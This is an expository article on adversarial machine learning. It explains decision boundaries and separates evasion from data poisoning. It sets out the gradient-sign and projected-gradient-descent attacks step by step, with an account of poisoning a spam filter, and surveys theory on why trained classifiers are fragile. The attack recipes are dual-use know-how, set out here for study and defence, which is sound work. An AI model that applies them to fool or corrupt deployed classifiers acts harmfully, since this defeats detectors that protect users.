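# Adversarial Examples, Data Poisoning and the Decision Boundaries of Classifiers

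## Decision boundaries and two ways to cause a wrong answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers now learn to do this from examples, which exposes them to two kinds of attack. In evasion, an attacker changes an input slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which the classifier learns, so that training produces a different classifier. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

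Both attacks can end in the same wrong answer, and popular accounts often run them together. A little geometry is enough to separate them.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function that assigns a label to an input written as a list of numbers. The numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email.

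Most classifiers reach the label by way of a score. In the simplest case there are two classes, A and B, and the classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant. A positive score means A and a negative score means B. With two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, the score could be

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

The weights 3 and 4 and the constant −10 are the classifier's parameters. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another, which here is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. With more input numbers, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is then the set of inputs at which their scores tie for the highest.

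The input (2, 2) has a score of 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, so the answer is A. The distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary is called the margin. Finding it for this input requires the gradient of the score, which is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input number changes. Here the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the amount the score changes per unit of movement in that direction. A score of 4 therefore gives a margin of 4/5 = 0.8. A high score does not by itself mean a wide margin, because multiplying both weights and the constant by ten raises the score of (2, 2) to 40 but leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged.

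Distance also depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The figure of 0.8 is straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single number. Subtracting the same amount from both x₁ and x₂ lowers the score by 7 for each unit, so by this measure the boundary is 4/7, or about 0.57, away. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers have changed, regardless of the amount. Lowering x₂ alone by a little more than 1 is enough to cross the boundary, so the ℓ0 distance is 1. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that an attacker may make under a stated norm. A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without both the norm and the budget.

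A neural network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and only the final layer computes scores in the linear way just described. The list that reaches the final layer is the network's internal representation of the input, and the space of all such lists is its feature space. (Security papers, including the one by Suciu and colleagues, often use "feature space" for the measured attributes of the input itself.) The boundary between two classes is flat in feature space but bends in the space of the original pixels or words, where no short formula gives the margin. The gradient of a score with respect to the input is still easy to compute, but it varies from one input to another, so an attacker follows it in small steps.

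Training sets the parameters. The developer supplies inputs with their correct labels and chooses a loss, a number that is small when the score agrees with the label and large when it does not. One common loss for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score if the correct label is A and the negative of the score if it is B. At (2, 2) the loss is about 0.02 if the label is A and about 4.02 if the label is B. Training lowers the total loss over all the examples, usually by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The position of the boundary therefore depends on the training data.

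### One input, two attacks

Suppose an attacker wants (2, 2) to come out as B.

One way to cause a wrong answer is to move the input. The attacker moves it 0.9 units straight towards the boundary, subtracting 0.54 from x₁ and 0.72 from x₂. The new input, (1.46, 1.28), has a score of −0.5, so the classifier labels it B. The classifier itself hasn't changed, so it would still label the original (2, 2) as A, along with every other input it labelled A before.

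The other way is to leave the input alone and change the constant from −10 to −15. Now (2, 2) scores −1 and is classified as B. The boundary has moved one unit, from 0.8 on one side of the input to 0.2 on the other. A poisoner normally plants training examples rather than editing the constant directly. If the attack works, training produces parameters with this effect.

Moving the boundary also changed the label of every other input whose old score lay between 0 and 5. For example, (3, 1) used to score 3 and now scores −2, although the attacker was not targeting it. Suciu and colleagues call this collateral damage and measure it as the ratio of the poisoned classifier's performance to the clean one's. An attacker who wants to cause a single error without being noticed needs that ratio to stay close to 1. Shifting an entire straight boundary is imprecise. With a more flexible classifier, an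 attacker may be able to bend the boundary around one target and leave the rest in place.

Evasion moves an input across a fixed boundary, while poisoning moves the boundary itself. Evasion is therefore possible only for an attacker who controls the input. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit the app, which rules out evasion, but might succeed by planting training examples that shift the boundary so that the detector classifies the app as malware.

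Adversarial inputs do not change the decision boundary of a finished model, however many it receives, although they are often said to "skew" or "distort" it. They can change the boundary only if the model learns from them, either because the operator collects them for the next round of training or because the system keeps updating itself in use. The inputs have then become training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) described periodic retraining on new data as typical for spam filters, virus detectors and systems that watch networks for intruders.

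Inconsistent terminology has probably added to the confusion. In the abstract of *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) use "adversarial examples" for perturbed inputs that attackers craft "either at training or at test time". Other writers use the term only for inputs to a trained model.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on the subject began with email spam filters. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam message could get it past a linear classifier and leave it readable. Biggio and Roli count these altered messages as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. Spammers were doing much the same by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones.

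Attacks on training data soon followed, and the earliest known one, from 2006, worked against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In the same year, Marco Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on learning systems into those that happen during training and those that happen afterwards. Huang and colleagues, from the same research group, later gave the definitions that became standard. A causative attack alters the training process by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack sends inputs to the classifier and, where possible, observes its outputs, without changing how it is trained. Causative attacks are now called poisoning, and evasion is the best-known exploratory attack.

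They also modeled the contest as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data used to evaluate the classifier. The algorithm learns from the data it receives, and its predictions are then compared with the true labels. An exploratory attack uses only the second procedure. A causative attack may use both and coordinate them, so it can also include the kind of manipulation found in exploratory attacks.

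Huang and colleagues demonstrated an attack that changed only the training data. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its user's mail and scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. They sent it messages containing a large part of the dictionary. Once the filter had trained on these as spam, it counted ordinary words as signs of spam and began to filter out legitimate mail, which the attackers had never altered. They reasoned that a user who loses enough real mail will switch the filter off.

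Research on these attacks extended to neural networks in 2013, when two groups independently developed the method that most later work builds on. Both expressed the attacker's aim as a mathematical objective, then used gradients to find the input that best meets it. Battista Biggio and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers, support vector machines (a family of classifiers popular at the time) and small neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues applied it to deep networks for recognising objects in images. They looked for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found that the change could be too small for a person to see. They also coined the term "adversarial example". Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors date the field from its conference publication in 2014. Biggio and Roli regard this as a mistake, because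 a decade of work on spam and malware came before it.

### The current names

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing to an official vocabulary. The latest final edition is from March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which are models that take actions on their own.

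The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) uses "evasion" only for attacks that modify inputs to a deployed model. It defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample, which excludes anything in a training set. Poisoning covers all interference during training. It is data poisoning if the attacker controls part of the training data and model poisoning if the attacker controls the parameters. Changing a parameter from −10 to −15 by hand would be model poisoning, while altering the training data so that training produces −15 would be data poisoning.

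Poisoning attacks can be divided by aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, as the dictionary messages did to SpamBayes. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model err whenever an input contains a particular pattern. Any of these attacks is called "clean-label" when the attacker supplies training inputs but does not control their labels. That restriction is realistic for malware detectors, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database but antivirus tools assign its label.

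### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. An attacker may be able to read a model's weights but not change them, or may slip examples into a training set without seeing the rest of it. How useful knowledge and control are depends on the attack.

| | Evasion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reading them gives exact gradients | The final weights do not exist yet; known starting weights help if the victim adapts a public model |
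| Queries | The answers show where the boundary runs | The answers help in building a stand-in model, and later show whether the poison worked |
| Training data | Not required, but useful for building a stand-in model | The attacker must add, alter or remove some of it |
| Labels | No role in attacking a finished model | The attacker may set them, or may control only the inputs |
| The input to be misclassified | The attacker must be able to change it | No control required, except in backdoor attacks |

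Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it shows the worst that could happen, and because a defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of it is of little use. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries. Some services return scores, which let the attacker estimate the gradient by trying small changes to the input. Others return only the label, so the attacker has to locate the boundary by finding where the label changes. Recent label-only methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks are those in between white-box and black-box.

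An attacker without useful access to the victim's model can train a substitute, called a crafting model, on similar data and read its gradients. The attacker uses these gradients to compute a perturbation and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim's model. Poisoners use the same method and need it more, because the model they want to corrupt has usually not been trained yet.

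Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals, which is enough to collect a similar data set. Suciu and colleagues worry instead that researchers overestimate what attackers know and can do. A commercial malware detector may mix features anyone can work out, such as the system functions a program calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. They therefore describe an attacker by four things: the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm the attacker assumes, the training examples the attacker holds, and the features the attacker can change. When they restricted an existing evasion attack in these terms, it transferred less well than earlier work had suggested.

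The worked example helps show why the last of the four matters. If the attacker can change x₁ but not x₂, reaching the boundary from (2, 2) takes a move of 4/3 instead of 0.8, so a budget of 0.9, which was enough before, is now too small.

Real attackers may not use this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients.

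## How many tiny changes add up to a different output

In the worked example, moving (2, 2) across the boundary meant changing both numbers by about 0.57, more than a quarter of their value. Image classifiers can fail after far smaller changes. Researchers often test them with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each pixel value by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. That is about 3% of the range and hard to see. The best-known explanation of adversarial examples is that an image consists of thousands of numbers, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a different output.

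### Adding up the changes

Take a linear score with d inputs, Σwᵢxᵢ + b, where Σ means adding over all the inputs. Changing input i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants the score as low as possible. The best plan is to subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative, so that every term pulls the same way. The score then falls by

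ε Σ|wᵢ|

For the two-number classifier, the sum of the absolute weights was 3 + 4 = 7. With d inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the sum is md, so the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

If a coin flip instead decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, roughly half the terms raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The change in the score averages zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is ε√(Σwᵢ²), or εm√d when every weight has size m.

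A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and every weight of size 0.05, the worst-case perturbation changes the score by 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Random noise of the same size per value typically changes it by 0.0314 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09. An image with a score of 4 would drop to −0.8 under the worst-case perturbation and receive the other label, but its score would stay close to 4 under random noise. A classifier can therefore label noisy images correctly and still be easy to attack.

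Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favour nearly linear components because these make training easier. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Many people had instead blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, and a year earlier Szegedy and other colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space.

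### One step: the gradient-sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to the score, but at any given image the gradient does the same job. The fast gradient sign method uses it to build an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to get ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the worst change within the budget for a two-class linear classifier, but for a network that is true only if the gradient stays the same along the whole step.

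The attack uses the sign of the gradient because its budget is set in the ℓ∞ norm. This budget lets every pixel move equally far, however small its gradient, so the attacker moves them all to the limit. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step points along the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, and an ℓ2 attack raises it by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

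In the 2014 experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% at a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15% at a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images. The MNIST changes were easy to see, although people could still read the digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changes about as small as the last bit of an 8-bit image altered one network's answer.

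Two further experiments supported the linear account. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the gradient-sign direction for one digit, the class scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines. The network misclassified the digit over a long, continuous range of ε, which does not look like scattered pockets. They also trained a network on images with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, about what one would expect from the cancellation argument.

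### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the gradient turns along the way, a single long step can miss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a simple remedy, the basic iterative method, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update with random starting points, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

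xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value or outside the valid brightness range.
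5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used typical settings, with α equal to a quarter of ε, 20 steps and three restarts. If the budget ε is 8 brightness levels, α is 2, and a pixel with an original value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the pixel starts at 95 and the gradient always favours brightening it, its value rises by 2 at each step until it reaches 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient changes sign partway, the pixel's value starts to fall, which cannot happen in the one-step method.

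The loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, so PGD could stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the peaks themselves lay far apart. They concluded that attacks relying only on gradients were unlikely to do much better. Because the experiment tested only one search method, it does not rule out a perturbation with a higher loss. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so that gradient does not account for every adversarial example.

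PGD matters most against networks that someone has tried to defend. Training on gradient-sign examples makes networks partly resistant to that one-step attack, but PGD still defeats them.

### Why straight steps reach a curved boundary

The margin calculation from the linear case, score divided by gradient length, extends to any number of classes. If S_A is the score of the current class and S_B the score of a rival, the estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary between them is

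(S_A − S_B) / ‖∇S_A − ∇S_B‖

In a curved network the estimate is good only if the gradients change little over that distance.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds for most two-layer networks with random weights. The inputs have length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. For networks with smooth units, the score and the length of its gradient are both about 1. The curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with distance, is only about 1/√d. A step of length r along the gradient therefore changes the score by about r, with an error of at most about r²/(2√d). For d = 3,072 and a step of length 2, the error is around 0.04, ignoring constants. This step is under 4% of the input's length but is more than enough to flip the sign of a score near 1.

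The output of such a network can curve in complicated ways over distances comparable to √d, but the nearest boundary is so much closer that the attacker reaches it before the curving matters. ReLU networks have kinks at very small distances, where individual units switch on or off, so the proof for them needs a separate argument.

Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights. For any fixed input whose entries all have absolute value at most 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. When most of the entries are well away from zero, that length is on the order of the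 input's own length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. Much shorter perturbations would not work in general, because even a random linear classifier typically requires one of this order.

A simplified version of their proof, which follows the gradient continuously instead of in one step, uses three facts that hold with high probability:

- The score is no larger than some constant a.
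- The gradient at the input has length at least C.
- Within a distance 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long everywhere in that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive score becomes negative.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a two-class output and layer widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU. The most important assumption is that the weights are random. An untrained network's labels are meaningless, so "adversarial" here means only that a tiny change flips the label. The theorem shows that these networks are fragile before training, but it does not address whether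 training makes them more or less fragile.

Trained networks are much less linear than this theory might suggest. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before the change in its internal representation departs by more than 10% from the linear prediction. In random directions, the median distance for each of the seven main trained networks was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel. In the most sensitive direction, it was much shorter. Of the three networks they also measured before training, two had stayed nearly linear up to 6.9 and 13.2 gray levels, so training shortened their range about 40-fold or more.

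They then examined DeepFool, an attack that computes the nearest boundary from the current gradients, steps slightly past it and repeats. The first step would always succeed if the classifiers were linear, but it changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier. Still, it usually produced most of the predicted change in the score gap (a median of 66% to 94%), and the attack typically finished within four steps. The first steps had a median size of only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. The boundary is probably so close that one-step attacks with budgets of several gray levels can succeed even though the linear prediction is badly wrong at that distance, because the score has to move by only a small part of the predicted amount.

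The distance estimate is also useful on trained networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses a version of it to choose which wrong classes to target. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks at the time, tried the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Ranking the classes by score gap divided by gradient difference instead reproduced all of AutoAttack's successes on two image benchmarks, added some new ones and ran five times faster. In one case the attack succeeded with a class that the network had ranked 52nd.

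### Whether more pixels make attacks easier

Developers usually begin training with weights of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that the spread of a unit's output does not depend on d. The calculation at the start instead kept every weight at 0.05 regardless of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that with the usual weights, the sum of the absolute weights grows like d/√d = √d, so the earlier prediction of growth in proportion to d was too strong. They proved that the √d rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of architecture. With a budget of 8/255, the worst-case change is about 1.7 for 3,072 inputs and about 12 for a colour image 224 pixels on each side, which has 150,528 values. The typical random change is 0.03 for both.

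Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had made a more basic objection. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, d. The attacker can then change the score by more, but also has to change it by more to flip the classification. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once at 200 × 200, which is about 50 times as many pixels. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but in both cases this is about 0.16 per pixel when spread evenly over the image.

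Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the opposite with convolutional networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a separate network for each size. Accuracy stayed the same, while the gradients and the vulnerability grew roughly with √d. The two results are compatible if the linear classifier learned a smooth, enlarged copy of its old weights, as its weight images suggest, while the convolutional networks kept much of the random structure of their initial weights.

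The largest test so far is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, rather than enlarging small ones. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten generators. For each data set and resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, and with two methods of cleaning the input), for a total of 192 networks. They attacked each network with an iterative gradient method and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough for 90% of the attacks to succeed.

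| Network and data set | 64 pixels | 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust, food | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | about 6 times |
| Most robust, image generators | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | about 23 times |
| Undefended ResNet-50, food | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | about 8 times |
| Undefended ResNet-50, image generators | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | about 132 times |

These are squared changes, so the sixfold reduction in the first row means the typical change per pixel fell from about 4.5 gray levels to 1.9. An exact √d rule would reduce the squared change 39 times, the ratio of the pixel counts. The measured reductions fall on both sides of that figure, so the rule is a rough guide at best. An image 400 pixels wide also contains fine detail that a 64-pixel version lacks, and a classifier may rely on it. The reduction was largest for the task of identifying image generators,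 where the distinguishing cues are probably faint.

Some theorems state that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions for any classifier, provided that each class spreads fairly evenly through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. The assumption therefore fails, and the theorems no longer guarantee adversarial examples for these classes. The researchers leave open whether the trend in their experiments comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

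### High-dimensional classifiers that resist attack

Having many input dimensions does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin constructed a counterexample with images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn all 5,000 pixels on the right to mid-gray, and a person would also find that image ambiguous. Small changes still add up across the pixels, but the difference between the classes adds up across them too.

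They also noted that the linear account does not predict how large a perturbation has to be. The changes that fool a linear classifier on handwritten digits are easy to see and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs can be invisible and look like noise.

Less linear models can be less confident in their mistakes on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

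Deep networks can also become more robust without losing any inputs. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, training against PGD weakened the effect of dimension. Strong enough training almost removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training barely changed the distance over which a network stays linear but greatly reduced the size of its response. From the smallest training budget to the largest, the predicted squared movement of the internal representation in random directions fell by a factor of about 1,700. Each small change to the input therefore contributes much less.

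The linear account explains how large gradients lead to wrong answers, but not why ordinary training produces gradients so large relative to the gaps between scores. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and propose that networks become fragile by packing more features into their internal representation than it has dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead links robustness to the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class. This dimension was lower in the more robust ImageNet models.

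## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

A tiny change can flip an answer only if the decision boundary runs close to the input. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It lowers the loss on a set of examples, so it controls which side of the boundary each example falls on. The loss hardly depends on where the boundary runs in the empty space around the examples, so the boundary can pass very near the data without lowering accuracy.

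### A tilted boundary

Suppose that the feature x₁ separates two classes, lying between 0.5 and 1.5 in class A and between −1.5 and −0.5 in class B. The other feature, x₂, stays between −0.002 and 0.002 in both classes. The obvious classifier uses x₁ alone as its score. Its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, and the input (1, 0) has a margin of 1.

Now change the score to

x₁ + 100x₂

On natural data the new term changes the score by at most 0.2, so every input keeps its label. But the gradient now has a length of about 100, and the margin of (1, 0) has shrunk from 1 to 0.01. The boundary has tilted to within 0.6 degrees of the line along which the data are spread. An attacker who lowers x₂ from 0 to −0.011 brings the score to −0.1 and changes the label to B. No natural input has such a value of x₂, so measuring accuracy on ordinary test data would not detect this weakness.

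Tanay and Griffin named this effect boundary tilting and offered it as an alternative to the linear account. They also worked out how many labels a tilt changes. For normally distributed data with variance v₁ along the useful direction and v₂ along the flat one, tilting the boundary from angle α to angle β changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan β) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan α)]

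If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels but makes the margin of a typical input about six times smaller. In two dimensions, a random nudge would often cross the tilted boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it rarely would.

Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilting on overfitting, or fitting patterns in the training examples that do not hold in general. They again used the images whose right half is black in one class and white in the other, but replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A linear classifier that was allowed some training errors had a boundary within about 3 degrees of the ideal one. The boundary tilted by about 87 degrees when the classifier had to fit every example, and barely visible changes to an image then fooled it.

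Classifiers trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s gave a similar result. Each used a different strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The angle between the trained boundary and the one halfway between the average 3 and the average 7 was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength, so some tilting is useful.

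The penalty worked only when the classifier used raw pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data beforehand to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer. They suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem, but their experiments covered only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

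### Weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) identifies another possible cause besides overfitting, one that needs no errors or accidents in the data. When a training example updates a neuron in the first layer, it adds a multiple of itself to the neuron's weights. If every example is zero along some direction, training never changes the weights in that direction, so they keep their random initial values. An attacker can exploit those weights by moving an input in that direction.

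Let d be the number of entries in each input and ℓ the number of directions in which the data do not vary. If k of the network's m neurons are active for a given input, the part of the score's gradient that points away from the data has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with high probability. This is about 0.47 when half the neurons are active and the data do not vary in nine-tenths of the directions. At that rate, the distance needed to change the score substantially is much smaller than the length of the input, which is around √d if its entries are around 1.

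A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example in a curved network, so a separate proof was needed to show that one exists. That proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). For images with 3,072 values, no network with ten or more neurons meets this condition. Real images also vary at least slightly in most directions, although 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore demonstrates a mechanism in small networks, but it is unclear how much of the fragility of large networks this mechanism explains. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights strongly enough, reduced the problem.

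### Where gradient descent leads

Theorists often describe gradient descent as maximising the margin. The phrase refers to finding the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, which does not by itself guarantee robustness. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights do give the widest margin, because the margin is the score divided by the length of the weight vector.

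Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, followed by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, connected this problem to neural networks. Their result covers networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. It assumes an exponential or logistic loss and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network fits its training data well enough, the direction of its parameter vector converges to a stationary point of the smallest-parameter problem. (A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the best solution.)

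Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that small parameters and wide margins can conflict in a network with two layers. Take 100 training examples, half from each class, in 10,000 dimensions. Each has length 100 and is perpendicular to all the others. Two ways of classifying them are:

- **A neuron for each example.** Every neuron is active near its own example and inactive near the rest. The score at an example has size 1 and a gradient of length 0.02, so it takes a move of 50 to bring the score to zero.
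- **A shared direction.** The network adds up the class A examples, subtracts the class B examples and scores each input by its overlap with the result. The score at an example again has size 1, but the gradient has length 0.1, so a move of 10 is enough.

The shared direction is fragile because the attacker can move a little along all 100 examples at once. It also works with much smaller parameters. Half the sum of their squares can be as low as 0.2, compared with about 100 for the first design. Vardi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every network to which gradient flow can converge is fragile in the same way, however many neurons it has. With n examples, a single perturbation of length around √(d/n), added for one class and subtracted for the other, flips the label of every training example.

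Their proof requires the training examples to be nearly perpendicular and fewer in number than the dimensions. It also covers only attacks on those examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed some of these limits by assuming that the data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. There can then be far more examples than dimensions. They proved that the trained network classifies new inputs accurately but is fragile on them, even though a robust network exists. The number of clusters must still be fairly small, at most around √d if the centres are random and the clusters wide.

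In other settings, gradient descent does approach the widest margin. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, asked how long this takes in about the smallest case possible. Their network has one input, x, and two ReLU neurons:

score = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training set consists of x = 1 with a positive label and x = −1 with a negative one, so the best boundary is at 0 and the widest margin is 1. The result holds for the exponential loss, a fixed step size of at most 0.5 and a starting loss below 0.5, which is low enough that the network already classifies both points correctly. For almost all starting weights that meet this condition, the gap between the actual margin and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

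After a while, each neuron responds to only one of the two points, and the boundary sits at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

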